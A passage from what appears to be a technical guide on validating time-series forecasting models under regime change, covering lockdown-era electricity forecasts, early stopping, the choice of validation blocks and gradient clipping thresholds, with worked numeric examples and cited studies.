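| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
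| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mix of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The ordinary GAM's percentage error was 3.5 times as large in the first month of lockdown as before it, and its RMSE rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts. The comparison is imperfect because the first period is mostly autumn and winter, while the others are in spring. All the errors are also somewhat understated, since the models used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts. But the 1.39 percent error described the model fairly up to 15 March, and it would have been the same without a lockdown.

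Updating the model helped a great deal, and letting its coefficients jump at the start of the lockdown helped more. But Obst and colleagues chose that start date partly in hindsight. The lockdown officially began on 17 March, and they set the start a day earlier because demand had already changed. They also split the lockdown in mid-April because behaviour had stabilised by then, which a forecaster in March could not have known.

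Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, and Obst and colleagues found that it helped them forecast French demand only at the start of the French lockdown. They measured how the Italian coefficients had moved and applied the same movement, scaled for size, to the French model. This reduced the RMSE from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts over the first two days. By the second period, the adjusted model's error was almost twice that of the unadjusted one, because Italian demand had recovered faster.

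A regime change can make a model useful even if earlier validation would have rejected it. The Saturday model had an error of 8.33 percent before the lockdown and would have failed any sensible validation. In the first month of lockdown, when weekdays came to resemble Saturdays, including it in the combined forecast reduced the error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. It was still inaccurate on its own, but its forecasts were too low while the others were too high, so the errors partly offset each other.

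Fast adaptation can also be harmful. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) forecast French and German demand up to a year ahead, using exponential smoothing to track the current level. Forecasts made during the spring 2020 lockdowns carried the low level forward, but demand soon rebounded, so the forecasts were too low for much of the year. The break was still hard to model even when the lockdown dates were added afterwards. In April 2020, the record was compatible with both a lasting fall and a temporary one, which would have required different forecasts.

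### Models tested on later periods

Recent benchmarks score models repeatedly on new data, so they may record changes as they happen. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests pretrained forecasting models on 17 continually updated datasets, including weather, river flow and market prices. The models forecast well on this new data, but they ranked very differently than on older, fixed benchmarks.

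This is a good reason not to rely on an old ranking, but it doesn't show that regime change caused the difference. The new benchmark also uses different datasets, and some models may have trained on the old ones. A cleaner test would evaluate the same models on the same series over several years.

The GitHub benchmark by Garza and colleagues could eventually test whether the leading models stay ahead after a major change, but a few weeks or months of forecasts are not enough. Its first published results stop on 12 February 2026, four days after the first hourly forecasts. Four pretrained models took the top places. Among the simpler methods, repeating the value from the previous season had the best average rank for point forecasts, and averaging the whole history had the worst of all eleven models, as one would expect when the level of a series keeps changing.

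The clearest recent measurements of how models age come from outside forecasting. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) study two classification tasks and the prediction of star ratings from product reviews. They train each model on all data up to a cutoff, test it on every period, and arrange the results in a table with one row per cutoff and one column per test period. Each row shows how a model's performance changes over time without retraining.

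One task was to classify American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Convolutional networks were about 93 percent accurate on the period they had trained up to and 79 percent accurate on later ones. A small, simple network fell only from 69 to 62 percent. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models often lose accuracy fastest. On average, though, the convolutional networks were still far more accurate than the small network on later portraits, and they lost their lead only on the most distant years. When the task was to sort scientific papers by subject, the different types of model started within about a point of each other and all lost around 3 points.

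These percentages do not apply to forecasting, where a model usually receives recent values as inputs and can partly adjust without retraining. But the shop can still build the same kind of table of cutoffs and test periods from the rolling origin, which already tests the model fitted at month 72 on every later block. If that model's errors rise sharply in a year when a newly trained model does well, retraining is helping. If both do badly, the year was hard to predict for some other reason, or the new model had not yet seen enough of the change.

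## Early stopping and the choice of validation block

Each time the shop retrains a neural network, it also has to decide how long to train it. Training starts from random weights and makes many passes through the training rows, called epochs, adjusting the weights to reduce the training loss. In the first epochs, the network mostly learns patterns that also hold in other data. Later it increasingly fits the noise in the training rows, so the training loss keeps falling while the loss on other data starts to rise.

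Early stopping ends the training near that turning point. The forecaster sets aside a validation block and proceeds as follows.

1. Train for one epoch.
2. Calculate the loss on the validation block, without adjusting the weights.
3. If this is the lowest loss so far, save a copy of the weights.
4. Stop if the loss has not improved by more than a set tolerance for a set number of epochs, called the patience. Otherwise, return to step 1.
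5. Restore the saved weights.

The last step is easy to forget. With a patience of ten, the network in memory when training stops is usually ten epochs past its best version.

In the simulations in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, Jensen and Koopman (2026) train on the first 60 percent of each series, use the next 20 percent to decide when to stop, and test on the final 20 percent. Their patience is 50 epochs. They set the tolerance to 0.01 percent of the validation loss after a short preliminary run, so the rule does not depend on the units. They also find that early stopping makes the size of the network less important, as validation loss is similar for all but very narrow networks.

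Patience varies widely. Albelali and Ahmed set it to ten epochs for their LSTM, and a study of share returns discussed below used two. A short patience saves time, but a random rise in the validation loss can then end training too soon.

### The number of epochs is a fitted setting

Training for 20 epochs produces 20 versions of a network, and early stopping keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of stopping criteria, stresses the choice of validation measure because it determines which version is kept. If the shop cares about the squared error of its three-month forecasts, it should use that as the validation measure.

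Like any score used to choose a setting, the validation loss of the chosen version is too optimistic to report. The bias may be small, because successive versions of a network are very similar and chance affects their validation losses in much the same way, but the forecaster can't measure it without a separate test block.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) examined the code behind studies of recommender systems and found that some researchers had made the mistake of choosing the number of epochs on the test data. Others had reported different accuracy measures from different epochs, so no single version of the model had achieved all the published results.

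Choosing settings on the test data can also favour some models over others. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, compared three forecasting networks in 28 combinations of dataset and horizon. They varied the number of lags rather than the stopping point, but the principle is the same. Their own simple network was the most accurate in 19 cases when they chose the number of lags by test error, and in 24 when they chose it on validation data. On one dataset, at the longest horizon, choosing on validation data raised the mean squared error of a rival model, iTransformer, by 42 percent and left that of the simple network unchanged.

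### Fit, stop, refit and test in every fold

In walk-forward validation, the forecaster repeats the whole procedure inside each fold. The table shows this for the shop's four folds, with the latest 12 available rows as the stopping block.

| Fold | Fit on origins | Stop on origins | Refit on origins (optional) | Test on origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–55 (50 rows) | 58–69 | 6–69 (64 rows) | 72–83 |
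| 2 | 6–67 (62 rows) | 70–81 | 6–81 (76 rows) | 84–95 |
| 3 | 6–79 (74 rows) | 82–93 | 6–93 (88 rows) | 96–107 |
| 4 | 6–91 (86 rows) | 94–105 | 6–105 (100 rows) | 108–117 |

Each fold has the usual gap of two rows before the test block and, for the same reason, another before the stopping block.

The optional refit retrains the network from new weights on all available rows, including the stopping block, for the number of epochs just chosen. If the shop skips the refit, it tests the first network, which was trained without the stopping block.

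Early stopping may select a different number of epochs in each fold. The final score therefore measures the whole procedure, and the shop should use the same procedure to build its final model. It would fit on origins 6 to 103, use origins 106 to 117 to decide when to stop, and then refit on all 112 rows if the test also included a refit.

Other studies use the same structure with different block lengths. In *Day-ahead electricity price prediction applying hybrid models of LSTM-based deep learning methods* (2021), an outer loop tests the model on one day at a time, and an inner loop splits all the earlier data into a training part followed by a validation part. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* makes every choice using the training and validation windows, then runs the selected model unchanged on the test block.

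Some methods need another block. *Information Flow and Market Risk* reserves 252 observations for choosing parameters and, after a gap, 63 more for learning how to combine its models. If the same block were used for both, the combination could give too much weight to a model whose settings happened to suit that block.

### Different blocks, different stopping points

After a regime change, the choice of stopping block can greatly change the model. Suppose that φ, the share of one month's deviation from normal sales that carries over to the next, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The shop wants one-month forecasts from a model whose only coefficient is its estimate of φ. The training rows all come from before the change, and by chance the value that fits them best is 0.9. The estimate starts at zero and moves 30 percent of the remaining distance towards 0.9 in each epoch.

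The monthly shocks have a variance of 25, as before. The expected squared error is 25 plus the variance of sales times the squared error in φ.

| Epoch | Estimate of φ | Loss on a block before the change | Loss on a block after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 44.51 | 25.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 33.08 | **25.10** |
| 3 | 0.59 | 28.02 | 26.09 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 25.94 | 27.40 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 25.18 | 28.62 |
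| 6 | 0.79 | **25.00** | 29.62 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 25.05 | 30.40 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 25.16 | 30.98 |

With a patience of two, a forecaster who uses the earlier block stops after epoch 8 and restores the model from epoch 6, while one who uses the later block stops after epoch 4 and restores the model from epoch 2. The epoch 2 model is better if the new regime lasts, with a loss of 25.1 against 29.6, but the epoch 6 model is better if φ goes back to 0.8, with a loss of 25.0 against 33.1. The forecaster can't tell from either block which will happen.

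Stopping sooner helps in the new regime only because the correlation between months weakened. If φ had risen to 0.95 instead, the loss on the later block would have fallen in every epoch, and using that block for early stopping would have led to longer training.

The losses in the table are also averages over many possible blocks, but the shop would have only one. Even if the new regime lasts, epoch 6 would look better than epoch 2 on roughly one in five 12-month stopping blocks.

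### Stopping on the held-out fold in blocked cross-validation

In blocked cross-validation, using the same held-out fold to decide when to stop training and to measure the error can make the error look too low. Suppose the last fold comes entirely from after the change in φ. The forecaster would stop at epoch 2 and report a loss of 25.1. Anyone choosing the number of epochs before that fold began would have had data only from the old regime, and would have chosen epoch 6, with a loss of 29.6.

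The score is therefore 4.5 too low, even though the model never trained on a held-out row. Leaving a gap around the fold would not help, because the information leaks through the choice of epoch.

This shortcut also gives the forecaster no way to decide when to stop training the final model, which trains on every row and so has no held-out fold. They could train it for the average number of epochs across the four folds, but that would differ from the method they scored.

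A better solution is to take a stopping block from each fold's training data. When the shop holds out origins 34 to 61, the gaps recommended earlier leave 74 training rows. Using origins 106 to 117 to decide when to stop, and leaving out the two rows before them, reduces the number to 60, which is a large loss for a neural network.

The forecaster could instead choose a single number of epochs for all the folds, the one with the lowest average loss. This causes less bias than choosing separately for each fold, because one number has to suit the whole record, and the final model can use the same number. The average loss is still slightly optimistic, so the forecaster needs a later test block to measure the error.

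### Recent data for training or for stopping

The most recent data usually resemble the future most closely, so they are the best guide to when to stop training and often the most useful data to train on. In fold 3, using the latest 12 rows for early stopping keeps the network from training on the 14 rows nearest the test, including the two in the gap.

*HiTS-CL* (2026) tested this trade-off on knowledge graphs, which are collections of dated facts about relations between entities such as people or countries. The model updates each time a new set of facts arrives. Training on the whole new set and validating on the previous one worked slightly better than holding out 15 percent of the new set for validation. This suggests that the newest data were more useful for training than for validation. However, the model had presumably trained on the previous set one update earlier, so this validation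 may have measured how much it had forgotten more than how well it would predict.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025), which used TabReD, a benchmark of eight large datasets with dated rows, such as house sales, loan applications and restaurant orders. The usual split trains on the oldest rows, validates on the next ones and tests on the newest. In every experiment, Cai and Ye kept the test data later than the rest and changed only how they divided the earlier data between training and validation.

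They first tested three kinds of neural network, changing one aspect of the split at a time. They measured improvement as the percentage fall in RMSE or, for yes-or-no predictions, the percentage rise in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one.

| Change to the split | What stayed the same | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
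| Training data closer to the test | Validation and test data | 1.62% better |
| Validation data further from the training data | Training and test data | 0.59% better |
| Validation data before the training data instead of after | Distances from the training data to the validation and test data | 0.91% worse |

The first result concerns what Cai and Ye call training lag, and the second concerns validation bias. If the validation data come right after the training data and the test data come much later, the validation data differ less from the training data than the test data do. The forecaster may then keep a version of the model that overfits the old data. Moving the validation data later makes the gap between training and validation more similar to the gap between training and test.

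The third change made the models worse, but reducing the training lag improved them by more. Cai and Ye therefore recommend training on everything up to the start of the test period and validating on the oldest rows. They compared this split with the usual one and with a random validation split, using 11 methods, including boosted trees and neural networks.

| Split of the data before the test | Average improvement over the usual split | Average increase in the standard deviation of results |
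|---|---|---|
| Random validation rows | 2.17% | 154% |
| Oldest rows for validation | 2.18% | 16.7% |

Both splits let the model train on recent data, and their average accuracy was almost identical. The random split gave much less stable results, although the 154 percent figure overstates the typical increase in variability. The median increase was 75 percent, but two boosted-tree methods, whose results barely vary under the usual split, had increases of 456 and 616 percent.

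The comparison of stability is also uneven. For the random split, Cai and Ye pooled results from three different splits, with 15 training runs each. Their own split is fixed, so its results vary only between training runs. Some of the random split's variation therefore comes from drawing different validation rows, though anyone who uses a random split does face that variation.

Almost all of the 1.62 percent gain from reducing the training lag came from two of the eight datasets. House-price predictions improved by about 9.7 percent and predictions of whether shoppers would redeem an offer by 3.0 percent, while predictions on the other six datasets improved by an average of only about 0.03 percent. For XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree methods, the same two datasets accounted for 2.02 of the 2.06 percent gained from Cai and Ye's recommended split.

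Cai and Ye note that these two datasets are the most unevenly spread over time. They gave each block the same number of rows, so the blocks could cover very different lengths of time. The size of the benefit may therefore depend on how quickly the data change and how much time the stopping block covers. In the temperature dataset, moving the training data closer to the test data made predictions about 0.8 percent worse.

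Cai and Ye also used the validation data to tune the models' other settings, usually with 100 trials for each method, so their experiments don't measure the effect of early stopping alone.

### Random validation does not justify random testing

These results concern the validation split and do not justify random test splits. When the test data come after the data used to build the model, an unsuitable validation split leads to a worse model, but the test still measures that model's error on later data. Choosing test rows at random can make the score itself wrong.

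In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of ad-click prediction, three models had AUCs 0.0135 to 0.0141 higher on random test rows than on the nearest future day for one starting date, but the differences were no larger than 0.0009 for another. A forecaster therefore can't correct a random test score by subtracting a standard amount.

Testing on a random split can also change which model looks best. Cai and Ye cite TabReD, which found that methods that predict from similar past cases did very well on shuffled data but lost much of their advantage when the test data came from a later period than the training data.

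### How far the tabular results apply to time series

Each row in these tabular datasets is a separate case, and its inputs describe it at the time of the prediction. *Beyond IID* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes such tasks as predicting "in" the future and forecasting as predicting "for" the future. A model that estimates house prices in June has June's information about each house, while the shop's three-month forecast for June has to rely on sales up to March.

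Rows cut from a single series also overlap, which makes it riskier to choose validation rows at random. A flexible network can reduce its validation loss by fitting noise that neighbouring training and validation rows share. The validation loss may then keep falling after the network has started to overfit, so that training stops too late.

Validating on the oldest rows avoids most of this overlap. The shop could use origins 6 to 17 for early stopping, leave out the next eight rows and train on origins 26 to 117. It would have 92 training rows, compared with 98 if it validated on the latest rows, but they would include the newest data. If the series has changed recently, however, the validation rows would all come from the old regime. Cai and Ye's argument for validating on the past assumes that the data change at a similar rate throughout, which a sudden jump violates.

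A later study, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), adopts Cai and Ye's method but uses the same benchmark, so it adds little evidence about whether the method works for lagged series.

### Refitting for the chosen number of epochs

Refitting lets the forecaster use the latest data first to choose the number of epochs and then to train. Chalvatzis (2026) used it in *Which Past Matters?* to forecast the returns of up to 1,000 US shares over periods of 5 to 120 minutes. For the January 2025 test, one version of the model was trained on May to October 2024, with November and December as the validation block for early stopping. Chalvatzis then trained a fresh model on all eight months for the chosen number of epochs and tested it on January.

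He repeated this for 22 test months and 12 ways of choosing the training data, making 264 refits. The number of epochs ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 4. The study did not compare refitted models with models that kept their original weights, so it does not show whether refitting improved the forecasts.

When refitting, the forecaster also has to choose whether to keep the number of epochs or the number of weight updates the same. Many networks update their weights after each small batch of rows, so an epoch with more rows contains more updates. Training for the same number of epochs on eight months instead of six means about a third more updates. The better choice probably depends on the data. If the network updates its weights only once per epoch, as in Jensen and Koopman's method, the two options are identical.

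The refitted model also has no validation block, so nobody can check it before using it. New random initial weights could lead to a poor result even if the first run went well. Chalvatzis reduced this risk by starting both runs from the same initial weights.

After a recent regime change, refitting may add little because the new rows are a small part of the training data. If the shop in the earlier example adds 12 months with φ = 0.4 to 90 months whose best fit is 0.9, the best fit to all the data falls only to about 0.87. Nearly all the benefit of the new data comes from stopping at epoch 2.

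### Fixing the number of epochs in advance

A simpler option is to fix the number of epochs before training. The shop could take the typical number from its first two folds and use it in the last two. The last two folds would then need no stopping block, and the shop could train on all the available rows from the start.

The number of epochs has to be chosen using data from before the test block. It applies only to the training settings used to choose it, because a different learning rate, batch size or gradient clipping threshold changes how far the weights move in an epoch.

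In Chalvatzis's study, a fixed four epochs would have been close to the chosen number in many months but far from it in others. It is unclear whether fixing the number would have made the forecasts worse. Some of the variation in the chosen number may have been noise from using only two months to decide when to stop.

### Using several validation periods

A single validation period can be unusual. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model meant to forecast influenza from January 2021. If 2020 is the only validation year, the forecaster will choose the version that did best in the first year of the pandemic, and that version may do badly in a more typical year. They recommend several validation periods in sequence, each preceded by its own training data. But they consider this too complex and slow for most researchers, and their own fairer comparison uses a single validation set.

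In the table of losses by epoch, averaging the two blocks would lead the forecaster to choose epoch 4, with a loss of 25.9 in the old regime and 27.4 in the new one. This epoch isn't the best for either regime, but it avoids the large loss from guessing the wrong regime. Averaging seems sensible when the forecaster can't tell whether a recent change will last.

Chalvatzis tried a version of this with three consecutive two-month validation blocks. He trained a separate model for each block and used the median of the three best epoch counts for the refit. This made extreme choices less common. With six months of training data, the largest epoch count chosen was 6, compared with 11 when the same sampling method used one block. Choosing the count this way took about three times as many training epochs.

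The forecasts did not consistently improve. The version with one validation block and six months of training data was the most accurate single model for horizons of 5 to 15 minutes, while versions with three blocks were most accurate at 20 to 30 minutes. Chalvatzis identified the best models after seeing the test results and used a single random seed for the initial weights, so these differences are weak evidence for either approach.

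A forecaster with many series can also validate across series. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) bases early stopping on the equally weighted average of two losses, one from later data in the training series and one from series that the model has not trained on. Equal weighting keeps the larger group of series from dominating. This makes sense for a model that has to forecast both the series it trained on and new ones.

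### Keeping the stopping block separate from the test

A stopping block, the data used to choose the stopping epoch, can accidentally overlap the test period. In *SPLICE*, Zinflou (2026) checked how much this mattered for a model that fills 91-day gaps in hourly series, most of them electricity use. The original set-up allowed such an overlap, so Zinflou reran the whole procedure with a stopping block that ended before the gap.

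Using a separate block produced a median change in mean squared error of zero across 12 series. The error was exactly the same in six series, higher in four and lower in two. The largest increase was 50.6 percent and the largest decrease was 12.0 percent. Zinflou concludes that the overlap gave the model no advantage, because a leak should have pushed the errors in one direction.

That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. Only six series changed, and changes of this size could easily hide a small advantage. The 50.6 percent increase came from a lighting series whose results across random seeds already had a standard deviation of about 40 percent of their average. The check used only one seed, so much of that increase may be due to chance.

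Filling gaps is also somewhat different from forecasting, since the model knows the weather during the missing period. The shop has less data than most of these series, and its stopping block would be only 12 rows long. Keeping that block separate from the test takes very little data, and the shop then doesn't need to estimate how much an overlap would lower its score.

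## Gradient clipping and the choice of its threshold

How much a network learns in a given number of epochs also depends on the size of its weight updates. At each update, the training software calculates the gradient g, a list of the slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight. Plain gradient descent then subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is the learning rate. A few unusual rows can make g very large, and one such update can undo much of the earlier training.

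Gradient clipping limits the damage. Clipping by norm replaces g with

g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared components, and c is the threshold. A gradient with a norm below c stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length c. Clipping by value instead limits each component separately to the range from −c to c. With c = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8) under clipping by norm and (1, 1) under clipping by value. Only clipping by norm preserves the direction.

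The clipping formula uses only the current training rows and c, so clipping does not itself leak information from the future. A leak can come from how the forecaster chooses c, or from the scaling of the data, which determines how large an error c corresponds to.

### Exploding gradients in recurrent networks

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio proposed clipping gradients by norm in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). Mikolov had already used clipping by value, and the three found that the two methods behave similarly in practice.

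Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every time step, so the effect of a small change in a weight can compound. In the simplest case, with a single weight w and a starting state of 1, the state after t steps is wᵗ and its derivative with respect to w is t·wᵗ⁻¹. After 50 steps, the derivative is about 5,300 if w = 1.1 and about 0.3 if w = 0.9. Pascanu and colleagues picture the loss as a wide valley with one steep wall. An ordinary update at the wall throws the weights far across the valley, while a clipped update keeps them close enough to continue the descent.

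"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" found that clipping reduced both training and test error in experiments on music and text. The paper concludes that clipping makes the loss easier to minimise and does not work by preventing overfitting. It suggests choosing the threshold c by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and reports that training is not very sensitive to c for a given task and model size. This low sensitivity is reassuring for stable data, but the typical gradient norm can change when a series becomes more volatile.

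### A level shift with and without clipping

Suppose a model has one parameter, its forecast of the level of a series, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then the forecast minus the true level. The true level shifts by 4, and the model trains on noise-free data from the new level with a learning rate of 0.1.

Without clipping, each update removes 10 percent of the gap, so the gap falls to 1 or less after 14 updates. With c = 1, each update reduces the gap by only 0.1 until it reaches 1, which takes 30 updates. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, give the general rule that a clipped update moves the weights by at most ηc, so covering a distance R takes at least R/(ηc) updates.

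After 20 updates the gaps are about 0.5 and 2. If monthly noise has a variance of 1, the mean squared errors are about 1.2 and 5. A forecaster who stopped there might conclude that the clipped model cannot adapt, even though its gap would fall to 0.12 after 50 updates.

| Size of the shift | Gap after 20 updates, no clipping | Gap after 20 updates, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
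| 4 | 0.49 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 6.00 |

Without clipping, 12 percent of the gap remains whatever the size of the shift, but with clipping the remaining share rises from 12 to 75 percent as the shift grows. A clipped model can therefore recover quickly from a small shift and slowly from a large one, so a forecaster who measures recovery speed by adding an artificial shift to the record should try several sizes.

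These step counts illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how a real network will behave. Many forecasting networks use the Adam optimiser, which already rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Including recent sales in a network's inputs also helps it adapt.

### Noisy gradients and bias

When each gradient comes from a small random batch of rows, clipping can change both the model's final parameters and how long training takes.

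Suppose 90 training rows have a target of 0 and ten have a target of 10, and the model again forecasts a single level. The mean, 1, minimizes squared error. If training updates the level on one row at a time with a clipping threshold of c = 1, each of the ten high rows pulls the level up by the same limited amount, however far away it is. The upward and downward pulls balance when 0.9 times the level equals 0.1, at a level of about 0.11. More generally, they balance at c/9, so the bias disappears only when c reaches 9. A lower learning rate reduces the random movement around the balance point but not the bias.

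If the forecaster averages the gradient over all 100 rows before clipping it, the rows' contributions to the gradient cancel out at 1, and clipping only slows training. This is easy to do with a record as short as the shop's.

Koloskova and colleagues prove that clipping noisy gradients at a threshold c can leave an unavoidable error, measured by the gradient norm, of order min(σ, σ²/c), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. When c is large compared with σ, doubling c halves this error and tripling σ makes it nine times as large.

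The noise may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, describe the tails by a number α between 1 and 2, with lower values for heavier tails. For a clipping threshold c, their upper bound on the bias from clipping is proportional to 1/c^(α−1), and their bound on the clipped gradient's mean squared error is proportional to c^(2−α). With α = 1.5, making the threshold four times as high halves the first bound and doubles the second. If c is fixed, some error can remain however long training lasts. Setting c in proportion to K^(1/α), where K is the planned number of updates, lets the error keep shrinking in longer runs.

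The best theoretical argument for clipping is that it makes failed training runs rare. Armacki, Bajović and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* that, with a suitable threshold, the probability that a run has not reached a small gradient eventually falls almost exponentially with the number of updates if the noise has finite variance. It falls more slowly if the noise has heavier tails. This matters for a refitted model because there is no validation block to reveal a failed run. However, the result applies to very long runs, and the shop's runs would be short.

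Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, note that most proofs for heavy-tailed noise need large thresholds that grow during training, while practitioners often use a small constant such as 0.25. In their language-modelling experiments, such small thresholds eventually clipped the gradient at every update. Every update then has length ηc, the learning rate times the threshold, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. They found that clipping did no better than normalised gradient descent, which has one fewer setting to tune because the learning rate alone sets the length of each update.

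These results concern how well training minimises the training loss. They don't address whether that loss still describes the future after a regime change.

### Telling an outlier from a new regime

Clipping is most useful when an extreme value is a one-off error. Suppose the shop updates the one-parameter model once a month, using only the latest row, and a typing error puts one month's figure 40 above the true level. Without clipping, the model moves by 4 and takes 14 months to get back within 1 of the true level. With clipping at c = 1, it moves by 0.1.

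To weigh this benefit against the slower adaptation, we can add up the squared gaps over the following months. Without clipping, they total about 84 after either a lasting shift of 4 or the typing error. With clipping, they total about 223 after the shift and almost nothing after the error. Clipping therefore reduces the total error only if such typing errors are more than about 1.6 times as common as such shifts.

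The first month of a new regime can look exactly like an outlier. Later data can distinguish the two, but clipping depends only on the size of a gradient, not on whether the change lasts. In the example with 100 rows, the ten high values could be errors scattered over the record or the first ten months of a lasting new level. If the training software shuffles the rows, then in both cases the model settles near 0.11 with c = 1 and near 1 without clipping.

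| What the ten high values were | Future level | Squared gap, c = 1 | Squared gap, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Start of a new regime | 10 | 98 | 81 |

Neither forecast is good in the new regime, because 90 of the 100 rows come from the old one, but clipping makes it worse.

A threshold that adjusts during training might help. *Yellowfin and the Art of Momentum Tuning* (Zhang and Mitliagkas, 2018) added adaptive clipping to an automatic tuner to keep training stable. A simple rule for monthly updates would set c to the median of the latest five gradient norms, including the current one, but never below 1. One extreme month would barely change the median, so the rule would still clip it. After a lasting shift of 4, the median would rise at the third update, and the gap would fall to 1 or less after 15 updates, almost as fast as without clipping. This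 works only if the rows arrive in time order, since shuffling mixes the new months with the old ones.

### Thresholds chosen in forecasting studies

Forecasting researchers often choose the clipping threshold c on validation data, as they do other settings. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) tried maximum gradient norms of 0.01, 1 and 100 for a network that forecasts several steps ahead. The search selected 0.01 for electricity use and stock market volatility, and 100 for road traffic and shop sales.

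These choices are weak evidence about clipping itself. The search varied six settings at once and tried only 60 (240 for volatility) of 2,646 possible combinations, so a threshold may have been selected because it was paired with a good learning rate or network size. Every selected value was also at one end of the range, so a threshold outside it might have been better.

For the volatility data, the model trained on data from before 2016, used 2016 and 2017 for validation, and forecast from 2018 onwards. Share prices were unusually calm in 2017, and volatility jumped in February 2018, just after the test period began. But the clipping threshold could not have slowed the model's adaptation in 2018, because the model was no longer training. Clipping affects forecasts only through the weights learned in training, so a threshold chosen in a calm period matters most when the forecaster keeps it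 while retraining on volatile data.

In *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019) retrained their Deep Momentum Networks, which choose positions in 88 futures contracts, from scratch every five years on all the data so far. Each time, they searched again over clipping thresholds from 0.0001 to 10. They used the latest 10 percent of the data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. For the 2005 models, that was roughly the preceding year and a half. The weights of those models stayed fixed through the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2010 search could choose a new threshold with the crisis in the training data.

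They also capped values in the data at five standard deviations from a moving average. This limits outliers before the gradient is computed, and the cap gradually adjusts to a lasting shift in the data because the average moves too.

A later version, *Slow Momentum with Fast Reversion* (2021), handles regime change by giving the network an extra input, a score for how strongly recent prices suggest a change. It still chooses the clipping threshold (0.01, 1 or 100) by validation loss. Adding the score raised the average Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) from 1.62 to 2.16 before trading costs, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of clipping.

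Other studies chose very different thresholds. In *TACTiS* (2022), which compares models that forecast many series together, the search on traffic data selected 10,000 for two models and 10 for a third. In *Toto 2.0* (2026), the software company Datadog tuned the threshold for a family of pretrained forecasting models, using a small model and tuning the learning rate and other optimiser settings at the same time. The search selected 7.0, which Datadog then used for five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026) also clips by norm and, for each type of model, keeps the configuration with the best validation performance.

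A forecaster can't safely copy a clipping threshold c from another study, because the same value can have very different effects depending on the loss, the scaling of the data, the number of weights, and whether the software sums or averages the loss over a batch.

### What the threshold does under each validation scheme

None of these forecasting studies varied the clipping threshold and the validation scheme together, so the consequences below are inferred from how clipping works and still need an experimental test. A researcher could use Schnaubelt's artificial series to train the same network with several thresholds under each scheme, then compare each scheme's error estimates with the error on later data.

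In walk-forward validation, the main danger is choosing a threshold that suits only data with little noise. Suppose the one-parameter model is already at the right level and updates on one row at a time, with normally distributed noise and c equal to three standard deviations. Clipping then affects about 0.3 percent of updates. If the standard deviation triples and c stays the same, clipping affects about 32 percent, and the model corrects small errors about a third more slowly. If the noise is also skewed, as when a shop has occasional very high sales, clipping also biases the model.

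A calm training period also gives little guidance on which threshold to choose. If no gradient exceeds 3, thresholds of 3 and 100 produce identical models with identical validation scores. The forecaster may end up with a worse model, but the walk-forward score still measures its error fairly if the threshold was chosen using earlier data.

The threshold c should be chosen within each fold, along with the other settings, as in the nested procedure of *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*. Another option is to set c from the average gradient norm on each fold's training rows, as Pascanu and colleagues suggest. This takes less computation and needs no validation data, and the threshold adjusts when the training rows become more volatile.

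In blocked cross-validation, later volatility can influence both the threshold used in earlier folds and the score of the volatile block. Suppose a forecaster compares two thresholds on four blocks, the last of them volatile, and obtains these mean squared errors.

| Threshold | Each of the three calm blocks | Volatile last block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.65 |

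The threshold c = 10 has the best average error. A forecaster choosing before the last block would have picked c = 1 and had an error of 5.0 in that block, so the cross-validated error of 3.0 is too low by 2.0. Leaving a gap would not help, as with a stopping point chosen on the held-out fold, and the forecaster needs a later test block to measure the error. Choosing c = 10 for the final model may still be sensible, since the volatile period is now part of the past. Random cross-validation has the same problem, and it also mixes calm and volatile months in every fold, which hides how much the thresholds' performance differs between calm and volatile periods.

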